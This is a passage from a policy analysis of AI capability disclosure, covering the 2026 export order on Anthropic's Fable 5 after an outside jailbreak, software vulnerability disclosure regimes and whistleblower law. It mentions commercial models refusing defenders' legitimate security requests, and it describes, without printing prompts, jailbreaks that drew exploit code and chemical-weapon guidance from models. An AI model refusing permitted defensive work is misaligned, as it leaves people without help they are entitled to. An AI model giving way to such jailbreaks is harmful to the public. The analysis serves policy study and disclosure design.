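Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5, which went to a few trusted cybersecurity partners, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

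At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

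Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that finding is right, the bypass was a real vulnerability in Fable 5's safeguards but only gave attackers a capability they could get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

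Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps:

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence required for any foreign person | The same |
| June 26 | No change | No licence required for listed organizations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| June 30 | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |

Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the June 26 list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

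He withdrew the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and inform the government of malicious activity. These commitments appear in his last letter, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's own announcement also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, notice of significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

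These commitments are close to a reporting duty for a single company. They refer to misuse and jailbreaks rather than capabilities, but officials with early access could test for capabilities themselves. If Anthropic breaks its commitments, Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement, which would probably cost the company far more than any fine under California's law. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms are undisclosed and that Lutnick's letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal before Commerce acts again.

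### Did Commerce have the authority?

Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, examined the order in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* three days after Anthropic received it. The letter was not yet public, so he first considered which law Lutnick had used. He thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends these "is informed" letters to companies that export chips to China.

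Egan also questioned the order's breadth, because earlier letters had concerned particular customers and this one covered every foreign national in the world. He asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic if, as the company said, other models had the same weakness. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company. Egan wanted Commerce to explain what the threat was, what a company had to do to remove it, and whether other developers should expect similar orders. He doubted that the industry or the public could ever get those answers from one-off private orders.

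The letter became public on June 16 and answered only the first question. Lutnick had relied on the 2018 act. He cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, but not the power over weapons of mass destruction. The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. On the interim controls, four members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, asked whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global 2026).

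It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user gets answers to prompts but never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over such access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

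Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government, and wrote in Lawfare that it had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". He has also raised the possibility that individual answers count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

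Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order on June 23. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

### Published information and model weights

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the Commerce regulations do not apply to published information and software, or to information that arises from fundamental research. They therefore generally do not cover a model that anyone can download. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic could plausibly have argued that Fable 5 was also published, because so many people used it. That argument seems weaker than the one for downloadable models, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy.

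Under this exclusion, a researcher can generally post a technical finding online without a licence, but may need one to send the same details, if unpublished, to a foreign regulator in confidence. The rule makes sense for protecting free speech and science, but for dangerous capabilities it favors public disclosure, the kind most likely to help an attacker.

Unpublished weights fit export law better than access to a model does, because someone with the weights has most of what they need to run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule adding the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, a developer can generally send its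 weights to an evaluator in London without a licence, though not to an embargoed country or a prohibited user.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing temporary category on its control list to publish technical thresholds for models that concern it. Published thresholds would answer some of Egan's questions, because every developer would know in advance which test results might lead to restrictions.

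### Does control discourage disclosure?

The June order gave developers a reason to reveal less. Amazon reported what Anthropic considered a minor bypass, and Anthropic lost its two newest models for 18 days as a result. In R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, critics ask whether the government now has a "kill-switch" it can use whenever someone reports a vulnerability. A developer worried about this might let fewer outsiders test its models or limit what they can tell officials. Cooperating beforehand had not protected Anthropic either. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

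OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government, which asked it to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought "optimal". An executive order of June 2 had described pre-release review as voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary it can be after what happened to Anthropic.

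The administration says Anthropic brought the order on itself. A senior official said that the company's reaction to the concerns about Fable 5 led to the controls (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic "failed to respond seriously". If that is right, developers should take reports seriously and talk to officials early. Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised to share more, which partly supports this view. Anthropic also could not have avoided the order by keeping quiet, since Amazon had made the discovery. Even after the order, Anthropic still disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October, although by then it had promised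 to keep the government informed.

This answer works better for a flaw in a public model, which outsiders can find, than for a capability in an unreleased model, which may be known only to the developer. A developer that stays silent about such a capability has a good chance of keeping it hidden. Companies also need to know what counts as a serious response, and Lutnick gave no criteria. The threat remains, because Emil Michael of the White House task force said in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

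Commerce could reduce the problem and keep its power to act by promising developers who promptly report a danger and contain it a chance to respond before any order, unless harm is imminent. Moran's bill would go further by giving developers immunity for what they report.

### When one law requires what another forbids

Export law can also forbid a developer from sharing something that another law requires it to share. Suppose Commerce restricts a model as it restricted Fable 5, and the model then breaks into a European company's network. The developer must report the incident to the EU's AI Office. A short report probably contains no controlled technology. But if the AI Office asks to test the model, giving its staff access would be an export under Lutnick's reading of the law.

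The developer could then face an EU fine for refusing and criminal penalties in the United States for agreeing. The Commerce regulations do not resolve the conflict, because they state that complying with them does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law. The developer could apply for a licence but might not get one before the AI Office's deadline.

A test report can raise the same problem even when Commerce has not restricted the model. If the report includes unpublished instructions for growing a pathogen that is on Commerce's control list, those instructions may be controlled technology. The developer could send only the scores and a general description, which would avoid most conflicts but make the finding harder for the regulator to check. Reports to an American office such as Cal OES cause fewer problems, since US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.

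Export controls can also restrict evaluators and staff. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Once the June order took effect, Anthropic could not have let the institute's British staff retest the model without a licence. Anthropic's own foreign employees also could not use Fable 5 to study the bypass, even though the government wanted the company to fix it. Commerce could prevent such problems by writing a standing licence exception for confidential safety testing and reports, limited to named regulators and evaluators in allied countries.

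### The test case under export law

The company in the test case has not exported anything or broken any export rule, so it has nothing to disclose to Commerce or the State Department. Nobody has proposed to transfer a weapon, so the engineer and the evaluation firm have no duty under section 126.1(e)(2) either.

But if Commerce learned of the finding, it could send the company an "is informed" letter before the model's release. Egan expected Lutnick to use the power over weapons of mass destruction, which would fit help with a pathogen better than it fit Fable 5's software flaws, though Commerce would still have to show that access to a model is an export. After such a letter, an engineer who was a foreign national could lose access to the model she was testing, and the evaluation firm might have to take its foreign staff off the project. The company could avoid all this, at least until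 release, by not telling Commerce, and no export rule would penalize it for that.

The unaffiliated researcher has more freedom, because the published model she tested is generally outside the Commerce regulations. She can tell a foreign regulator which model it is and what it can do. She should be more careful about sending the regulator unpublished instructions for growing the pathogen, which might need a licence even though the model that generated them does not.

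## Outside researchers and the rules on software vulnerabilities

The unaffiliated researcher in the test case can lawfully tell people that a downloadable model helps novices with a listed pathogen. But none of the laws so far gives her a reliable place to report it, or much protection if she does. Computer security has had a similar problem for decades, because outsiders often find flaws in companies' products. Researchers and companies developed a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure for reporting these flaws. China and the European Union have recently made parts of it compulsory.

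### How coordinated disclosure works

A person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, the maker repairs it, and then both publish the details. The finder agrees to keep the flaw secret in the meantime, traditionally for a few months. The maker has a reason to hurry because the finder is free to publish once that period ends.

A flaw in a common component can affect hundreds of products, so whoever finds it may need help reaching all the companies that make them. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports, arranged fixes with the affected companies and published advisories. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the procedure as a compromise that researchers and companies reached after a long struggle.

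American law does not generally require anyone to take part in vulnerability disclosure. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes a system that relies on researchers who want money and prestige and can tell any company they like at any time. The system works partly because a vulnerability does not have to stay secret for long. The paper cites a figure of nine days between report and fix in 2018 and 2019. Once users have installed the fix, the details are of little use to an attacker.

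### Two compulsory versions

Three Chinese government bodies issued rules on software flaws in July 2021, which took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarizes them. A company that provides a hardware or software product must report any flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and must also repair the flaw and warn users. The company must keep a channel open for reports from outsiders and keep a log of those reports for at least six months. If it refuses to correct a breach, or the breach has severe consequences, it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $8,000 to $77,000 at the time), and the manager responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

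The rules encourage outside researchers to report flaws to the government but do not require it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has dealt with it, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish at all. If they tell the maker about a flaw, the maker has two days to tell the industry ministry. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says researchers must submit every flaw they discover, which overstates their formal duty but is close to the practical result.

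Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report arises later. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, explain that manufacturers must report a flaw in their product once they learn that someone is actively exploiting it, along with any severe incident affecting the product's security. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) write in *Get Ready* that before these requirements, companies relied mainly on voluntary sharing for disclosure.

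| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the duty binds | Companies that provide a product | Manufacturers of products on the EU market |
| Trigger | Any security flaw in the product | A flaw that someone is actively exploiting, or a severe incident |
| Recipient | The industry ministry | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | 2 days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
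| Unaffiliated researchers | No duty to report, but limits on publishing | No duty to report |

*Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide to the law, gives the EU deadlines. The European Commission adds that in exceptional cases a national team can, for security reasons, delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries.

Requiring earlier reports gives the authorities more warning, but it also gives them information that is more dangerous. The Chinese ministry receives details of flaws that nobody has repaired and that attackers may not know about, whereas by the time a European agency receives a report, at least one attacker already has the information. An AI rule meant to reveal capabilities before anyone misused them would also need early reports, so it would have the same problem as the Chinese rules.

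### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache about a flaw in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The email included a working demonstration, as is normal in coordinated disclosure.

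The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel, describes what happened next. Apache thought a formal period of secrecy would be impractical for such widely used software, and its volunteers worked on the repair in public. On December 9 the engineer warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese social network, and Apache released the repair the next day. Within five days of the flaw becoming public, one internet company was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. The Chinese government told the board that Alibaba notified the ministry on December 13, which was 19 days after the engineer first reported the flaw to Apache.

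On December 22, Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud and would reassess it in six months. The company responded that its engineer had reported the flaw "according to industry practice" and that it had not at first realized how severe the flaw was (Caixin Global's *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug* (2021)).

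Alibaba may not have broken the rules. Log4j was not its product, and Duan and Xie say that only a product's provider has to report within two days. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty as also covering flaws in products that a company uses, which would have made Alibaba's report due by November 26. The evidence for the penalty is also second-hand. Reuters relied on state-backed media, and *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021) relied on unnamed sources close to the ministry. The board found no official public explanation, and the Chinese government did not answer the board's question about sanctions.

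If the press accounts are right, Alibaba lost a government partnership because its engineer reported the flaw to the software's maker and the company did not promptly tell the state. But the engineer's report led the maker to fix the flaw. The board worried that the episode would deter other researchers from coordinated disclosure.

### Has China used the reports for attacks?

Cary and Del Rosso traced the reports from the industry ministry, which must share them with the police ministry and a national emergency response center. That center's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (a Chinese intelligence service) and a Chinese military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. Hackers working for the Chinese state could therefore learn of a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it.

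It is less certain whether they have used flaws reported under the 2021 rules. In 2022 Microsoft found that hacking groups based in China were using an increasing number of previously unknown flaws, and said the rules were a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also found that a Chinese public database listed only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. This suggests that the ministry was not passing the reports it received to the makers, though it does not show that anyone used those flaws in an attack.

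Older evidence is more direct but concerns a different system. In 2017 Recorded Future, a security company, found statistical signs that the Ministry of State Security, which ran a vulnerability database, was delaying publication of serious flaws, probably so that its hackers could use them first. The 2021 rules did not yet exist, and companies reported their findings to that database voluntarily or under partnership agreements.

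The Log4j flaw does not help settle the question, because Alibaba reported it to the ministry four days after it became public. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence that Chinese state hackers had used the flaw before it was public. The ministry also has a legitimate use for the reports, since they may help Chinese security companies detect attacks. None of this evidence links a particular attack to a report required by the rules, but it gives foreign companies good reason to worry. The US government faces the same temptation and has its own procedure for deciding which flaws to reveal to makers and which to keep for intelligence work.

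### Why a report about a capability is harder to handle

A report that a model can do something dangerous can help attackers, who learn from it which model to use and perhaps how to prompt it. A report of a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the repair, but a capability often has no such repair. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, still had its knowledge of virology after OpenAI fixed its refusals, so a report about that knowledge would stay useful to anyone who stole the model or found a way around the refusals.

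Who receives the report therefore matters more for AI than for ordinary software. An agency that also conducts cyberattacks would be a poor recipient for reports about hacking capabilities. A finder can also reduce the risk by leaving the exact prompts and answers out of her first report.

Cary and Del Rosso oppose a compulsory American database of software flaws, partly because foreign spies would target it. They also argue that the government could do little with the reports, because it does not defend private networks and software makers fix most flaws within days. The first argument applies fully to a database of AI capabilities. The second is weaker for AI, because a capability can remain dangerous for years and governments can respond, for example by asking DNA-synthesis companies to improve their screening.

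### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien and five colleagues, adapts the software procedure to AI. Under the 2024 proposal, finders would report to a coordinator, ideally a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", those able to reduce the harm, including government agencies, AI developers, and cloud computing and DNA-synthesis companies.

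Only the developers of powerful models would have to report, by deadlines that Congress would set. Employees, hired evaluators and outside researchers could report voluntarily and would have legal protection. O'Brien and his colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year. They thought outsiders might send many lower-quality reports, so known experts could receive an electronic signature that moved their reports to the front of the queue.

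In one of their examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in power grids and other systems so that operators can repair them. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

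Hacking is a favorable example for the proposal, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for defenders. Knowing how to grow a pathogen does not protect people from it as directly, and a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update. The proposal also assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that reliable tests for dangerous capabilities exist or will exist.

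In ordinary disclosure, a software researcher keeps quiet for a limited time and can then publish, which puts pressure on a slow company. O'Brien and his colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability, so a finder who cooperated would lose much of that leverage. The coordinator would therefore need some power of its own to make a developer act.

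### What exists now

Congress has not created this coordinator, but companies and academics have built parts of the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks and ways to prevent them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use it. The agreement serves the member companies, so outside researchers still need somewhere else to report.

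FLARE-AI, the proposal for a common reporting form, became a working tool in July 2026 and sends reports into CERT/CC's process. Its success depends on whether developers respond. After the export order in June, Anthropic also started a program for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

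Apart from FLARE-AI, these arrangements mostly cover ways to bypass a model's safeguards. If a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous help without a jailbreak, that finding may be out of scope.

### The legal position of outside researchers

The first obstacle is usually a contract. Developers' usage policies forbid users to seek harmful outputs, so a researcher who tests for dangerous capabilities breaks the policy and could lose her account. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements are so broad that they prevent participants from telling governments or other developers what they found, even after it has been fixed.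 Gleave runs an organization that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better terms, but the wording they quote supports their complaint.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer even less, excluding jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

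Outside researchers also have to worry about computer-misuse law. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-policy project disclose.io, examines what protection federal law offers them. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but by its own terms the policy creates no enforceable right, and it does not stop companies from suing. A separate exemption lets researchers get around digital locks without breaching copyright law, but it is no defense to a hacking charge.

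None of the ten state AI bills that disclose.io reviewed makes outside researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour. The bills come from seven states and include those that have become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The project suspects that these laws will make research harder indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks has one more reason to make its models refuse any request that looks like hacking. It acknowledges that this is an inference. Such refusals already cause problems for defenders. When Hugging Face staff investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models blocked their requests for help, so the staff had to use a downloadable model instead.

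disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which covers only unauthorized access. It would also add a sentence to each bill saying that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. These changes would help somebody who uses a model to test a client's network. They would do little for somebody who tests the model itself without the developer's permission.

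Two other proposals come closer to what an outside researcher needs. Draft guidance from NIST recommends that developers give a safe harbour to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, but the guidance is voluntary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers who sign confidentiality agreements should still be able to notify governments and other affected developers, and to publish a general account once the problem is fixed or after a reasonable wait.

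A statutory safe harbour would have to protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans as well as prosecution. It would also need conditions, since a person caught seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Requiring a prompt, confidential report would exclude most people who invented that excuse after being caught. Growing a listed pathogen should remain a crime, even when done to prove a point.

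### Would a duty without protection be fair?

China's rules, the Cyber Resilience Act and the 2024 proposal all require makers to report but let unaffiliated researchers decide whether to do so. That seems right, because a researcher who faced a penalty for silence might still have to admit in her report that she had broken a usage policy or even a law. Her safest choice would be not to test models, and the government would learn less. She is also badly placed to judge whether a finding meets a legal trigger when even professional evaluators disagree about what their own results mean.

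A duty to report would help protect a researcher who had signed a confidentiality agreement, because a court is unlikely to punish her for telling the authorities what the law requires. But a legislature could give her the same protection by granting her a right to report and making any contract that forbids it unenforceable.

Requiring developers to receive reports would be more useful. If a rule like China's on open channels and logs had applied to SpaceXAI, it would have had to keep a dated record of Barton-Cooper's email. At present a developer has a reason to ignore such messages, because a record that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it. Under Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, ignoring them might also delay the start of the seven-day deadline. A legislature could remove that incentive by starting the deadline when a credible report arrives.

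### Whom to tell about a downloadable model

The Chinese and European rules on software flaws would not require the company in the test case to report its model's help with a pathogen, because that help is not a security flaw in a product and nobody is exploiting it. The engineer and the evaluation firm have no duty under these rules either, and their contracts may forbid them to tell outsiders.

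The unaffiliated researcher is in less legal danger than someone testing a hosted model, because she runs her own copy and has no account to lose. But coordinated disclosure depends on a repair, and a repair could not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The developer could still change its next version. If the developer were a Chinese company and treated her finding as a security flaw, it would have two days to tell the ministry. The platform that distributes the model could remove it, which would slow new downloads. The researcher could also use FLARE-AI to reach CERT/CC, although that center's main expertise is in arranging repairs.

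DNA-synthesis companies may be the most useful to tell. They could check orders related to the pathogen more carefully without knowing which model had given the advice. Publishing the model's name would be the riskiest choice. O'Brien and his colleagues point out that defenders gain time only if attackers do not know about a capability or cannot access it. Anyone can get this model, so the only protection left is that few people know what it can do. That protection may not last long, because outsiders can test models cheaply.

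## Whistleblower protection and its fit with reporting duties

The engineer in the test case knows more about her company's model than an unaffiliated researcher could, but she could lose her job for reporting what she knows. Whistleblower laws forbid her employer to punish her for telling certain people certain things, though they don't require her to report anything. A reporting duty makes this protection more valuable, because if the company fails to report a fact it is required to report, that failure is a violation an employee can reveal.

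### Illegality and danger

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but fewer protect people who report a danger that breaks no law. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers only reports of violations. New York's law also covers contractors and reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk, according to LawAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers too, but only when government employees make them.

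It is generally legal to train a model that can help someone grow a pathogen. A California engineer who told a state agency about such a model would have no violation to point to, so the state's general whistleblower statute would not protect her. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

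Whistleblower laws that cover dangers usually require the danger to be "substantial and specific". This addresses employers' objection that some of their staff think every new model is dangerous, and that a law protecting all such beliefs would protect leaks of almost anything. A general fear of AI would probably fail the test, but a result showing that a particular model helps novices with a particular pathogen has a much better chance of passing. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

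### When silence breaks the law

Suppose a frontier developer loses control of a model, a bystander is injured, and the company discovers this on June 2. SB 53 gives it 15 days to tell Cal OES. If June 17 passes without a report, the company has broken state law, and the general statute protects any employee in California who tells a government agency. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the company did not report. Explaining the violation requires describing the incident, so the protection covers that description too. LawAI adds that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, to avoid needless calls to the attorney general.

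Employees can also report violations of SB 53's other rules, and some of these violations could involve a dangerous capability. If a large developer publicly states that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, an engineer whose tests show otherwise can report a materially false statement. The legislature weakened the rule against false statements by exempting those that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly. An engineer can also report that the company has departed from its own published safety framework.

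A company that doesn't disclose a capability may not have broken any of these rules. But under Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a covered developer would violate federal law if it failed to report a listed capability within seven days. California's general whistleblower statute covers violations of federal law, so the developer's employees there could disclose the failure to report without proving that the capability met a separate standard of danger.

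The reporting deadline also affects when employees are protected. An engineer who goes to an agency on the third day is not reporting a violation, because her employer still has four days left to report, so a shorter deadline would protect her sooner.

### SB 53's protection for reports of danger

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger when nobody has broken the law. Under the text published by FindLaw, a "covered employee" must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. An engineer therefore has to estimate how much harm a model might do, which even specialists find difficult.

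A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The definitions in the act's whistleblower provisions, available on FindLaw, give some support to the broader reading. They count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss, whereas the company's own duty to report a theft requires death or injury. Someone who guards the weights could therefore be a covered employee. An engineer who only uses an unreleased model to write code probably is not covered, even if they see it do something alarming.

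San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company. LawAI acknowledges one advantage of this limit, which is that people who work on these risks are likely to send better-informed reports. But the limit leaves out people who discover a danger by accident.

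Covered employees can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. This list does not include Cal OES. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and fired her.

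A whistleblower who sues must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. This burden matters because employers usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her objection. A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a large frontier developer.

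### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would create the first federal whistleblower protection written for people who work on AI. It went to the Senate's labor committee and has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July, but a 50–46 vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. By September 18, the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text and might use only the version written by the Senate committee, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. The whistleblower amendment may therefore never get its own vote, though the negotiators could still add it to the final text.

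The bill would protect reports to Congress, the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement and managers who can deal with the problem. It covers reports of violations of federal law that involve AI. It also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it does so only if the employee reports the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. She would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. Gitau and colleagues know of no other federal whistleblower law with this requirement.

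The requirement fits dangerous capabilities poorly. A company that finds its model can help a novice with a pathogen, delays the release, starts work on safeguards and tells nobody outside may well have responded appropriately. An engineer there who thinks the government should know anyway, perhaps because other companies will soon have similar models, would so have no clear protection. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the requirement. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, because as written it would not protect someone who revealed a company's failure to report under SB 53.

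An employee who won her case under the bill could get her job back, double back pay with interest, and other compensation. It is less clear whether back pay would include shares she had not yet received. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half were equity, an engineer out of work for a year would receive double back pay of $557,000 if only salary counted, or $1,114,000 if equity counted too. The bill also does not mention immigration status, and a foreign engineer who loses her job may have to leave the country.

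### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. *Article 87* of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends the directive to infringements of the Act. This extension took effect on August 2, 2026 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

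The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of an EU rule, even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful. A person can report a reasonable suspicion of a breach, a breach that is very likely to occur, or an attempt to conceal one. If a provider worded its reports to hide a dangerous capability without stating anything false, an employee could argue that it had defeated the purpose of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The argument would be weaker for an unreleased model because of the Act's research exemption.

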